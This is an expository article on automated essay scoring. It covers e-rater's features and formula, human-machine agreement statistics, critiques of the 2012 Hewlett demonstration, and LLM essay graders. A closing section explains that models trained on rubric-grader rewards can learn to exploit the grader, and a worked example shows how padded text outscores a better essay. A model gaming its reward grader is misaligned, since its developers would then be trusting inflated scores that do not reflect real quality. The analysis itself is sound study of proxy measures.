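# Automated essay scoring: agreement with human raters, gaming, and lessons for rubric graders used as training rewards

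## How automated essay scorers work and how agreement is measured

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to give an essay the score that a trained human rater would give it. The first working program dates from the 1960s. The best-known one today is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit behind the GRE and TOEFL, has run since 1999. These programs agree with human raters about as closely as human raters agree with one another, but people trying to exploit them have obtained high scores for padded, repetitive and even meaningless text. The subject is now relevant outside education because AI developers use language models to grade other models' answers during training, and those grades shape what the trained models learn to write.

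### Human scoring and the case for a machine

An essay test gives the student a topic, called a prompt, and a fixed time to write. Trained raters then score the essay, usually from 1 to 6, against a rubric, which is ETS (2010)'s term for the standards an essay must meet to earn each score. Scoring is holistic, meaning that the rater gives one number for the essay's overall quality instead of adding up separate marks for grammar, argument and so on.

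Large testing programs have traditionally paid two people to read every essay because one reader's judgment is not very dependable. Education Week (1995), citing an article by two researchers in the field, put the correlation between two judges at only about .50 to .60, where 1.0 means they ranked and spaced the essays identically. Averaging two scores cancels some of the error but doubles the cost of scoring. Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein, ETS researchers who worked on e-rater, regard the cost and effort of scoring as the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large tests (*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, 2006). A program scores essays cheaply and quickly, and it gives the same essay the same score every time.

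### Page's "trin" and "prox"

Ellis Batten Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, funded first by the College Entrance Examination Board and then by the United States Office of Education. He distinguished between *trins* and *proxes*, a distinction the field still uses, though seldom in his terms. A *trin* is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or at least correlates with it.

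Page used diction as an example in a 1966 passage reprinted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). A computer could not tell whether a writer had picked the right word, but it could calculate what proportion of the words were missing from a list of common words. Page reasoned that the student with better diction would probably be "the student who uses a less common vocabulary". Most later writers call the quality that a test is meant to measure the *construct* and its countable stand-in the *proxy*.

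Among students who are trying to answer the question, good diction and uncommon vocabulary tend to go together, so a count of uncommon words is informative. But a student who memorises rare words can raise the count without improving their diction. Les Perelman, a writing scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of machine scoring, compares this to a house lined with bookshelves, whose owner is probably well read, although interior decorators can also buy books by the foot.

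*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the working procedure. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Page's group guessed which countable properties might correlate with those judgments and wrote thirty routines to count them, one for each property. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer collected the counts. A multiple regression then found the weights that brought the weighted sum of the thirty counts closest to the teachers' ratings.

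Several counts tracked the teachers' ratings of overall quality well on their own. The correlation was .51 for average word length, .53 for the spread of word lengths, .34 for the number of commas, and −.48 for the number of words that appear on a standard list of common words. Essay length and the spread of word lengths had the two largest weights in the fitted sum. Together, the thirty counts had a multiple correlation of .71 with the teachers' ratings.

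Page also had teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers per essay. The same thirty counts predicted the pooled ratings of creativity (.71) slightly better than those of mechanics (.69). Commas and word lengths don't measure originality, so this result shows how well a program can predict ratings from correlation alone. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order, which means that most of the thirty counts would stay the same if someone shuffled the words within each sentence.

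The project was then shelved because students wrote by hand and nobody had a personal computer, as Page later told Education Week (1995). By the 1990s typed essays were common, and several competing systems appeared, including e-rater. Developers typically took a few hundred human-scored essays on one prompt, used a statistical procedure to pick the proxies that best predicted the scores, and repeated the process for the next prompt.

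### The ten features of e-rater V.2

The first version of e-rater drew on more than 60 features in this way. Attali and Burstein were unhappy with it because a feature could matter a great deal for one prompt and be absent from the model for the next, or even switch from raising the score to lowering it. Such models were also hard to explain to the people whose essays they scored. Version 2 uses ten fixed features, each recognisably connected to an aspect of writing.

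Four of them are error measures: grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The counts come from Criterion, an ETS web service that gives students feedback on their writing. Criterion's error detector learned from a large body of edited text how often particular pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech occur. It searches the student's essay for pairs that are much rarer than that record would predict. The style count covers things like overused words and very long or very short sentences. For each category e-rater computes

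rate = (errors + 1) / (words in the essay)

and takes the logarithm. The added 1 is there because many essays contain no errors of a given type, and zero has no logarithm. It has a side effect that Attali and Burstein point out. An essay of 200 words with no errors gets a rate of 1/200, or .005, and an equally clean essay of 500 words gets .002, so the longer essay looks more correct.

Two features measure structure. A program trained on essays annotated by people divides the text into discourse elements: introductory material, thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The *organization* feature compares these elements with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points each with a supporting idea, and a conclusion. Missing elements lower the value, and a fourth or fifth main point adds nothing. The *development* feature is the average length of the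 elements. One paragraph of Attali and Burstein's annotated sample essay contains introductory material, a main point and its support, so Perelman's description of both features as counting and measuring paragraphs is a little too simple for version 2. He is right that development measures length, since a sixty-word supporting idea counts for more than a thirty-word one, regardless of content.

*Vocabulary* and *word length* come directly from Page's proxies. The vocabulary feature uses an index of how common the essay's words are in English, and rarer words indicate a higher level. Word length is the average number of characters per word.

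The last two features compare the essay's words with those of earlier essays on the same prompt. For each of the six score levels e-rater builds a list of word weights from a sample of human-scored essays. The weight of word *i* at score level *s* is

W(i, s) = [F(i, s) / MaxF(s)] × log(N / N(i))

where F(i, s) is how often the word occurs in essays at that level, MaxF(s) is the count of the most frequent word there, N is the number of essays in the whole sample and N(i) is the number of essays that contain the word. A word found in every essay gets log(1) = 0 and drops out, while a word that few essays share counts heavily. The new essay gets a list of weights by the same recipe. The program then computes the cosine between the essay's list and each of the six others, a number that approaches 1 as the two lists put their weight on the same words in the same proportions. One feature is the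 score level with the highest cosine. The other is the cosine with the top level, which shows how closely the essay's vocabulary resembles that of the best essays.

None of the ten features checks whether a statement is true or whether a reason supports the claim it follows. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that systems of this type do not read and understand essays as people do. In a later, undated description of the engine, ETS adds discourse coherence and sentence variety to the list of features.

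### From features to a score

The ten values are in different units, so e-rater first standardises them. From each value *x* it subtracts the mean *m* of that feature in a set of training essays and divides by the standard deviation *s*:

z = (x − m) / s

An essay at +1 on a feature is one standard deviation above the average essay. The program then takes a weighted average of the ten standard scores and stretches it to the human scale:

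score = M + S × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) / C

The weights *w* add up to 1. *M* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of one human rater's scores on the training essays, and *C* is the standard deviation of the weighted average on those essays. Dividing by *C* and multiplying by *S* makes the machine's scores as spread out as the human rater's.

Organization and development carry the most weight. Organization alone accounted for 33% of the total in the model for American seventh-graders and 22% in the one for TOEFL, the test of English for foreign students. The two prompt-specific vocabulary features together averaged 15%. Even in a task from the GMAT, a business school entrance test, that asks candidates to criticise a flawed argument, features unrelated to content accounted for more than 70%. The exact weights seem not to matter much, since Attali and Burstein found that one fixed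 set for every programme did about as well as weights fitted to each.

Two invented essays illustrate the arithmetic. The short essay has 180 words and no detectable errors. Its six discourse elements are an introduction, two good points, a supporting idea for each point and a conclusion, and they average 30 words. It lacks the third point and third supporting idea expected under the organization feature. The padded essay makes one point three times in long words. It has 480 words, one error in each of the four error categories, and all eight expected elements, which average 60 words.

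Suppose that elements in the training essays average 45 words, with a standard deviation of 15. The short essay then scores (30 − 45)/15 = −1.0 on development, and the padded one scores +1.0. For grammar, the sign of the logarithm is reversed so that higher is better. The short essay gets ln(180/1) = 5.2 and the padded one gets ln(480/2) = 5.5. With a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, these become +0.4 and +1.0, so the padded essay scores higher even though it contains the error and the short one does not. The table uses the same figures for the other three error measures and plausible standard scores for the rest. The weights are also invented, but they follow the published pattern.

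| Feature | Weight | Short essay, z | Weight × z | Padded essay, z | Weight × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | .27 | −1.0 | −.27 | +1.0 | +.27 |
| Development | .17 | −1.0 | −.17 | +1.0 | +.17 |
| Four error measures | .26 | +0.4 | +.10 | +1.0 | +.26 |
| Vocabulary | .07 | 0.0 | .00 | +1.0 | +.07 |
| Word length | .08 | 0.0 | .00 | +1.0 | +.08 |
| Two prompt-specific features | .15 | +1.0 | +.15 | 0.0 | .00 |
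| Weighted average | 1.00 | | −.19 | | +.85 |

In Attali and Burstein's data, a single human rater's scores had a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 1.31. If *C* is 0.6, the short essay gets 3.67 + 1.31 × (−.19)/0.6 = 3.26 and the padded essay gets 3.67 + 1.31 × .85/0.6 = 5.53. These round to scores of 3 and 6.

Real padding might score lower because overused words, for instance, count against style. But style has a weight of only .05 in this example, so an essay that fell from +1 to −3 on that feature would lose .20 from its weighted average and still score 5.09. The formula has no step at which failure on one feature cancels success on the others, so a writer can make up for almost any weakness by doing more of something else the program counts.

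### Four measures of agreement

Developers judge a scorer mainly by how closely its scores match those of human raters on the same essays. Four statistics recur in the literature, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Take 20 invented essays to which a human rater and a program have each given a 3, a 4 or a 5:

| | Program: 3 | Program: 4 | Program: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
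| Human: 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Human: 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Human: 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays with identical scores, here the 14 on the diagonal, or 70%. *Adjacent agreement* is the share with scores no more than one point apart, here 100%. (Some authors use the term only for a difference of exactly one point, which would be 30%.) ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* reports about 97% exact agreement between the two ratings on the essay task of the GRE, the entrance exam for American graduate schools, and a one-point difference about 2% of the time. ETS does not specify there whether both ratings come from people.

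These percentages make a scorer look better than it is when most essays fall in the middle of the scale. A program that ignored the text and gave all 20 essays a 4 would reach 40% exact agreement and 100% adjacent agreement.

*Correlation*, normally Pearson's *r*, measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the table it is .73. It does not detect a constant difference in severity, so a program that gave every essay one point more than the human rater would have a perfect correlation of 1.0 and an exact agreement of zero.

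*Quadratic weighted kappa* addresses both problems. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement one would expect if the two raters kept their overall habits but handed out their scores without regard to the essays, and it counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

O(i, j) is the number of essays that the human scored *i* and the program scored *j*. E(i, j) is the number expected by chance, which is the number of essays the human scored *i* times the number the program scored *j*, divided by the total number of essays. Many textbooks divide each squared difference by a constant, which cancels out.

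In the table, six essays are off by one point and none by two, so the upper sum is 6 × 1² = 6. For the lower sum, the expected counts one point off the diagonal are 6 × 10/20 = 3 and 8 × 5/20 = 2, each occurring twice, which add up to 10. The expected count two points off is 6 × 5/20 = 1.5 in each of the two corners, and weighting both by 2² = 4 adds 12. Kappa is therefore 1 − 6/22 = .73. The program that gives every essay a 4 gets a kappa of 0, and the one that always scores one point too high gets .55. A three-point disagreement counts as much as nine one-point disagreements, so an occasional wild score lowers kappa sharply.

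All four depend on choices that have little to do with how well the program judges writing. Attali and Burstein note that shrinking the spread of the machine's scores towards the middle generally raises its agreement with human raters. Ordinary regression shrinks the spread automatically. They matched the spread of the human scores instead, arguing that a second rater should use the scale as fully as the first.

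The unreliability of the human scores also limits how high agreement can go, but a program whose errors are smaller than a person's can still match a human rater more closely than a second human does. In the standard model of test scores, where each rater's score is a true value plus independent error, two raters who correlate at .60 would each correlate at √.60, or about .77, with a perfect measure of the true value. Attali and Burstein argue that no measure could agree with a rater better than a second rater does, but e-rater did so in several of their own comparisons.

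A more basic problem is that agreement doesn't explain why the scores match. Attali and Burstein call it a common finding that a scorer that considers only essay length gets agreement rates almost as good as those of human raters, though such a system is, they say, clearly not valid. In testing, validity means that a score supports the conclusions people draw from it, while reliability means only that the score is consistent. In an example from ETS, one can measure an examinee's height very reliably and learn nothing about how well the examinee writes.

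### Advisories and the second human rater

Even early advocates of machine scoring acknowledged the objection that the computer may succeed only as long as everybody writes *good-faith essays*, in which writers answer the question and do not try to exploit the scorer. Page and his co-author Nancy Petersen called this the defensive objection. Raising a score without improving the writing is usually called gaming.

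ETS's main technical defence is the *advisory*, a warning from e-rater that an essay is unusual and that its machine score may be unreliable. Separate routines check for particular oddities. Perelman's list includes heavy repetition of words or sentences, text copied from the prompt, off-topic writing, essays that are much too short or too long, and structures that the program cannot parse. ETS has since added a routine to detect computer-generated nonsense. An obvious target of the off-topic check is the student who memorises an essay before the test and writes it out whatever the question.

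What happens after an advisory depends on its type. The repetition flag withholds the machine score and sends the essay directly to human raters. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) trace this flag to research in which invited writers tried to fool the program. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some flags were more consistent than others across writing tasks at identifying essays on which e-rater and human raters were likely to differ. Advisories catch only problems that someone has thought to look for, and e-rater scores unflagged essays with its ordinary formula.

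The other defence is to use e-rater only to check a human rater's score, an arrangement that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) call a check score. One human rater and e-rater both score the essay. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands and e-rater's is discarded. If they are not, a second human reads the essay and the final score is the average of the two human scores. For example, if a padded essay gets a 3 from the human rater and a 6 from e-rater, it goes to a second human rater and the 6 does not count towards the final score.

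Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued instead for contributory scoring on the GRE, in which the human and machine scores both count toward the result. The same essay might then average 4.5, unless a rule about large gaps applied. The GMAT combined e-rater with a human rater in a similar way by 2006. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) confirms that GRE essays receive an e-rater score as part of the evaluation, but does not explain how that score affects the final mark.

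Some programmes rely more heavily on machine scoring. The Texas Education Agency (2024) uses a hybrid system for its state tests in which a scoring engine sends human scorers the responses it rates with low confidence and those it classifies as unusual. ETS's own AI engine scores the writing tasks in the version of TOEFL introduced in January 2026. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) describes human ratings as training data for the engine and a source of oversight. Whether machine scores can be trusted without a human check matters more when people read fewer of the essays.

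### Rubric graders as training rewards

A *rubric grader* is a language model that scores a response against written criteria. It is given the original question, the response and the rubric. One criterion might be that a medical answer names the warning signs that require a doctor, or that an essay addresses an objection to its thesis. The grader marks each criterion, and a simple rule, often a weighted sum, combines the marks into one number. The grader processes the words in order and, unlike e-rater, has no fixed list of ten countable features. Its score is still a proxy for the quality the developer cares about.

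Developers use that number as a *reward* in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces several responses to the same question, and the grader scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This repeats with new questions, often many thousands of times.

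An examination candidate who wants to game e-rater has to work out what the program rewards, usually from only a handful of scores. A policy trained on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader without any such theory or any intention to cheat. If longer answers or a certain turn of phrase score better than their quality deserves, training reinforces them just as it reinforces real improvement, because it uses only the reward to distinguish them.

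## Studies comparing machine scores with human scores

Most of the evidence for automated essay scoring comes from studies with the same design. Researchers take essays that two human raters have already scored, score them with the program, and check whether the program agrees with a rater about as well as the raters agree with each other. The essays come from ordinary tests and classrooms, so the results describe how the programs perform on essays written in good faith.

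### Agreement on a single essay

Essay-scoring programs already agreed well with human raters in the 1990s. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) reviewed several such results. On essays by prospective teachers, the median correlation was .65 between two human raters and .72 between Page's program and a human rater. On essays by non-native English speakers, an early version of e-rater had a correlation of .69 with human raters. Its scores were within one point of theirs 92% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance.

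Attali and Burstein, who developed e-rater V.2, also conducted the main study of it. They used more than 25,000 essays on 64 prompts, written by pupils in grades 6 to 12 and by people taking the GMAT or TOEFL. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6. Attali and Burstein fitted e-rater to the first rater's scores and compared its output with the second rater's. In nine of the ten groups of essays, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did. The exception was the GMAT task that asks candidates to criticise a flawed argument.

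The human raters in these comparisons did not agree closely with each other. Attali and Burstein report ordinary kappa, which corrects for chance agreement but treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. For sixth-graders' essays, it was below .30 between the two human raters and between .30 and .33 for different versions of e-rater. One version left out the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same prompt, and it did about as well as the full program. E-rater could therefore match the human raters' level of agreement while using almost no information about what the essay said.

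Powers and colleagues got weaker results from an early e-rater on the GRE writing test. Two human raters gave the same score 68% of the time and came within one point of each other 99% of the time. E-rater gave the same score as a human rater 48% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. The researchers had 101 to 149 essays per prompt, about half of what ETS then considered necessary for training the program, which may have reduced its accuracy.

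### The ceiling set by human reliability

Raters' errors limit how closely any program can match them, and the standard model of test scores puts a figure on that limit. If two raters correlate at ρ, each of them correlates at √ρ with the true value, meaning the average that a very large number of raters would give. A program's correlation with one rater is then

r(program, rater) = r(program, true value) × √ρ

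For the prospective teachers' essays, a single rater's scores would correlate √.65 = .81 with the true value. Page's program correlated .72 with a human rater, which implies a correlation of .72/.81 = .89 with the true value. On this model, the program therefore predicted the average of many raters better than one rater could.

A program that only equals the human agreement figure of .65 would correlate at .81 with the true value, as a human rater does. About 35% of the variation in its scores would then be unrelated to the true value. In the model, the human rater's 35% is random error, and averaging in a second rater removes some of it. The program gives the same essay the same score every time, so its 35% has to come from properties of the text that it consistently over- or undervalues.

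The true value also includes any bias that the raters share. Powers and colleagues point out that human and machine scores could agree because both depend on something largely irrelevant to good writing, such as essay length.

### Length as a scorer

Attali and Burstein consider agreement on single essays insufficient to validate a scorer, because scoring by word count alone comes close to human agreement rates. They give no figures for this comparison.

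Perelman reports in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in human scores for essays written in 25 minutes. The correlation is the square root of that share, so a program that only counted words would correlate with a human rater at about .63 to .77. The two raters of the prospective teachers' essays correlated at .65.

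Length was less closely related to scores when writers had more time. It accounted for about 20% of the variance in scores (a correlation of .45) when students had an hour, and for 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In a study of psychology coursework with no time limit and a maximum of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%. Perelman concludes that length matters so much mainly because the tests give writers so little time. His figures come from different tests with different students and raters, so they differ in more than time. A word limit also lowers the correlation by making essays more alike in length. Still, the drop from around half the variance to a tenth or less is large, and people writing quickly on an unfamiliar topic plausibly differ mostly in how much they can write.

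E-rater's two most heavily weighted features, organization and development, closely track essay length, although e-rater does not count words directly and Attali and Burstein say they took great care to make its features relatively independent of length. Perelman reports that Attali and another ETS researcher found in 2008 that they could replace both features with the number of words. An agreement study is therefore much more informative if it also reports how well word count alone predicts the human scores on the same essays.

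### Two essays by the same student

Attali and Burstein preferred to look at whether a score on one essay predicts the same student's score on another. In a set of 7,575 school essays, almost 2,000 students had written on two different prompts. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at .59, and the average scores of two human raters correlated at .58. A single human rater was less consistent than e-rater in six of the seven grades.

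They also estimated how closely the two kinds of score would correlate if neither contained random error:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The corrected correlation was .97. The reliabilities were .59 and .58, which give a divisor of about .585, so the corrected figure implies a raw correlation of roughly .57 between e-rater's score on one essay and the human average on the other. Attali and Burstein conclude that e-rater measures virtually the same construct as the human raters.

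A consistent score shows only that the program measures something students carry from one essay to the next, which could be typing speed or a preference for long words. Most of e-rater's features had reliabilities in the mid-.40s, but of the two that depend on the prompt's vocabulary, one was below .20 and the other below .10. The features closest to content therefore contribute little to the consistency of the total score.

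Attali and Burstein cite a 1979 study in which 234 students took a multiple-choice test of written English and also wrote essays. The corrected correlation between the two sets of scores was .90, even though the multiple-choice test required no writing. People who are good at one part of writing tend to be good at the others, so two tests can rank students almost identically while measuring different things.

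### Outside indicators of writing skill

Powers and colleagues compared GRE essay scores with evidence of students' writing from outside the test. Prospective graduate students at 26 American colleges and universities wrote GRE essays and provided other evidence, including two pieces of coursework, their grades, and their own account of how well they wrote. The main analysis covers about 900 students who wrote one essay giving their view on an issue and one criticising an argument. The table shows how each kind of GRE score correlated with the other evidence.

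| Outside indicator | One human rater | Two human raters | E-rater | One human rater plus e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained raters | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Self-comparison with peers | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Success with kinds of writing | .22 | .26 | .16 | .23 |
| Overall grade average | .18 | .20 | .17 | .20 |
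| Success with writing processes | .17 | .20 | .13 | .18 |
| Grades in main subject | .12 | .14 | .13 | .15 |
| Coursework, professors' grades | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Writing accomplishments | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

E-rater did worse than two human raters on eight of the nine indicators, and the difference was statistically significant for at least half of them. The gap was widest for coursework graded by trained raters, which is probably the most direct evidence of how well the students wrote. Adding a second human rater to the first raised the correlation with the coursework grades from .31 to .38, while adding e-rater raised it only to .33. All the correlations are low, partly because the indicators are unreliable.

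Powers and colleagues suggest that e-rater's correlations may have been somewhat lower because it gave fewer very high and very low scores. This can't explain much, since stretching a set of scores leaves its correlations unchanged. A narrow spread matters only because e-rater rounds to whole numbers and so loses some distinctions between essays. The small training sets are a more plausible explanation. Students also write coursework without the 30- or 45-minute limit of the GRE tasks, so whatever e-rater gains from the link between length and quality in a timed test may help it less with coursework.

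Earlier results for Page's program show a similar pattern. Powers and colleagues report that its scores for the prospective teachers' essays correlated slightly less than human scores did with tests of reading (.39 against .43) and mathematics (.30 against .36), but slightly more with a writing test made up of editing and spotting errors (.47 against .45).

### The 2012 demonstration

The best-known agreement study is a 2012 demonstration by Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored it as part of a prize competition when American states were planning new tests with many more written answers. Six states supplied 22,029 human-scored essays on eight prompts. Nine developers, including ETS and Pearson, trained their programs on 60% of the essays. The reported comparison used a test set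 of 4,343 others.

Education Week (2012) reported that the nine programs' scores largely matched the human grades. The University of Akron's press release made a stronger claim of "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Shermis and Hamner wrote in their abstract that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones.

*Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) reports the results and disputes this reading of them. The figures in the table below come from that paper. Prompt 2 has two rows because the state scored ideas and style (2A) separately from grammar and spelling (2B). The *resolved score* is an essay's official score, which each state calculated from its raters' scores in its own way. Kappa here is quadratic weighted kappa.

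| Set | Resolved score | Exact agreement, two humans | Exact agreement, median program | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, median program (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two raters | .64 | .44 | .73 | .78 (.66–.82) |
| 2A | First rater | .76 | .68 | .80 | .70 (.62–.74) |
| 2B | First rater | .73 | .66 | .76 | .66 (.55–.69) |
| 3 | Higher of two | .72 | .69 | .77 | .72 (.65–.75) |
| 4 | Higher of two | .76 | .65 | .85 | .76 (.67–.81) |
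| 5 | Higher of two | .59 | .68 | .74 | .81 (.64–.82) |
| 6 | Higher of two | .63 | .64 | .74 | .76 (.65–.81) |
| 7 | Sum of two raters | .28 | .12 | .72 | .77 (.58–.84) |
| 8 | Sum of two raters | .29 | .16 | .61 | .68 (.60–.73) |

The human raters had higher exact agreement than the median program in seven of the nine rows, but the median program had higher kappa in five, so which did better overall depends on the statistic used.

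### Testing Perelman's critique

Perelman's main statistical objection is that the study compared the human raters with each other but compared the programs with the resolved score. In sets 3 to 6 the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. Suppose an essay deserves about 3.4, so that each rater is roughly as likely to give it a 3 as a 4. There are four possible pairs of scores:

| First rater | Second rater | Do the raters agree? | Resolved score | Does a program that gives a 4 match it? |
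|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4 | No | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 4 | Yes |

The two raters agree on such essays half the time, while a program that always gives these essays a 4 matches the resolved score three quarters of the time. The program can do this without judging quality any better than the raters, because it only has to learn that borderline essays get the higher score. The programs evidently learned this from their training data. In set 5, the human raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved score averaged 2.51, and the nine programs averaged between 2.44 and 2.54.

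This objection is valid. The median program had higher exact agreement than the two raters only in sets 5 and 6, and the scoring rule helped the programs in both. The rule also helped them in sets 3 and 4, but there they still had lower agreement than the raters.

Sets 1, 7 and 8 used the sum of the two raters' scores, which makes exact agreement an unfair measure for the programs. A rater could give an essay in set 1 at most a 6, yet the reported human averages are about 8.6, so the study must have doubled each rater's score to put it on the scale of the sum. Doubled scores are always even, so two raters who both gave a 4 agreed exactly at 8, whereas a program could miss by giving a 7 or a 9. Perelman overlooks this and counts set 1 as a human win by .17 over the best program.

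Correlation has the opposite bias. It favors the programs, because they are compared with the sum of the two raters' scores, while each rater is compared only with the other. Some of the raters' errors cancel in the sum, so any measure will correlate better with it than with one rater's scores. In the standard model the gain is a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two raters. In set 1 the raters correlated at .73 and the median program correlated at .80 with the sum. Dividing .80 by √(2/1.73), which is about 1.08, gives .74. After the same adjustment, the median program's correlation was .72 in set 7 and .63 in set 8, compared with .72 and .61 between the raters, so a typical program was about level with a human rater on these sets.

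Only Set 2 allows a like-for-like comparison, because its resolved score was the first rater's score, so the second rater and the nine programs all had the same target. The second rater agreed with the first more closely than any program did on every measure. (Perelman allows one exception on correlation, but it rests on an incorrect figure of .73 in one table; the correct figure, .80, is in another.) For ideas and style, the second rater's correlation with the first was .80, the median program's was .71 and the best program's was .74. With more than 300 essays in every test set, the .09 gap between the second rater and the median program is unlikely to be chance. The essays in Set 2 were also conventional argumentative essays, the kind of writing the claim was supposed to be about.

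Sets 3 to 6, which made up more than half of the test essays, asked for short answers about a text. One prompt asked pupils to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the raters had a list of acceptable obstacles. The rubrics for these sets rewarded understanding of the passage and did not mention the quality of the writing. Average length was between 99 and 173 words in five of the eight sets. The organisers had also removed all paragraph breaks, so the programs had incomplete information about structure and coherence between paragraphs. A manager of the project told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer essays, and that the states classed these answers as essays. That explains the sample, but results from it still provide little evidence of how well the programs judge extended writing.

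Perelman's weaker objection is that some programs would look good by luck, since he counts 405 comparisons between programs and resolved scores. This is a sound objection to picking out the best of nine programs on each essay set, but it hardly affects the medians.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that most of the criticisms did not make sense and that the critics had little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said the companies had let him test their software on the condition that he not run one. By then, one of the two groups of states developing the new tests had dropped its plan to have machines grade all of the writing. It now planned to have people score 40% of the writing section because the technology had advanced more slowly than it had expected.

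Randy Bennett, who holds a research chair at ETS, also re-examined the results with a colleague, Mo Zhang, in 2016. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a paper hosted by an Australian teachers' union, calls their analysis exhaustive and says it refutes any claim that the programs matched the reliability of human raters. That description comes from an opponent of machine scoring, but Bennett had no obvious reason to be harsh, since ETS was one of the nine developers. The fairest reading of the published tables is that the typical program came close to a human rater on several tasks but was clearly worse on the one prompt that allowed a direct comparison.

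### Language-model scorers in 2025 and 2026

A language model can score an essay from a rubric, without a training set of human-scored essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,545 essays from Estonia's national trial examinations. Two human assessors had marked each essay on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. The researchers had five OpenAI and Google models score each essay from the rubric, one criterion at a time, and compared the models' totals with the average of the two assessors' totals.

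On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o was off by 2.66 points on average and the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 4.24. Errors were larger on the twelfth-grade essays, where Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 3.35 points and GPT-4.1 by 4.97. Almost all of GPT-4.1's error was leniency. On average, it scored essays 4.68 points above the human average of 13.92, and telling it to be stricter only reduced this gap to 4.27. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the ranking of the essays, but it would matter a great deal in an exam with a pass mark.

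Karjus and colleagues also found that a model's total fell within the human range between 46% and 68% of the time for ninth-graders and between 36% and 55% for twelfth-graders. The bottom of this range is the sum of the lower human marks on each criterion, and the top is the sum of the higher ones. The range is often wider than the gap between the two assessors' actual totals, so the test is lenient.

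Their other benchmark, which compares a model's error on each criterion with how far the assessors were from their own average, is too strict. Each assessor's mark makes up half of that average and so pulls the average towards it. If the assessors' errors are independent and similar in size, a third assessor of equal skill would miss the average by about √3, or 1.7, times as much. A model whose error is somewhat above the human figure may therefore be as accurate as a person. In the 2012 demonstration, a similar mismatch between the human and machine comparisons favoured the machines.

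Karjus and colleagues also trained conventional statistical models on countable features of the text to score the five language criteria, which include punctuation and vocabulary. The statistical models did as well as the language models or better, although they had the advantage of giving fractional marks. All the language models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

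Other recent findings are mixed. In its review of the field, *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) cites studies in which language models' ratings held up across thousands of essays and several genres. It also cites others that found systematic disagreement with human raters, or accuracy that varied with the language, the genre and the writer's proficiency.

In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether a model that agrees with human raters also applies the rubric's criteria separately. They had 25 small open models score 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English, and seven reached a correlation of at least .6 with the human raters. The researchers then took highly rated responses and had another language model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each quality, they averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on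 the intact and damaged versions to get a "direction". They then shifted the model's activity along one of these directions while it scored a damaged response.

If a model judged grammar separately, a push in the grammar direction should change the score of a response with damaged grammar more than a push in the vocabulary direction would. The matching push's advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and it was not distinguishable from zero in any of the ten testable comparisons. This was true even of the seven models that agreed best with the human raters. Huang and colleagues note that human raters may do something similar, because a good overall impression tends to raise every mark. The models were small and had no training in following instructions, so larger models built for grading may behave differently, though agreement on the total score would not show whether they do.

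## Experts asked to write essays that fool e-rater

Agreement studies use essays by people trying to write well, so they reveal little about how a program scores essays written to exploit it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, a study for ETS, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick e-rater into giving the wrong score. The researchers argued that critics should be allowed to attack an automated scorer because their attempts would show whether its scores depended on features unrelated to writing ability.

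### How the study worked

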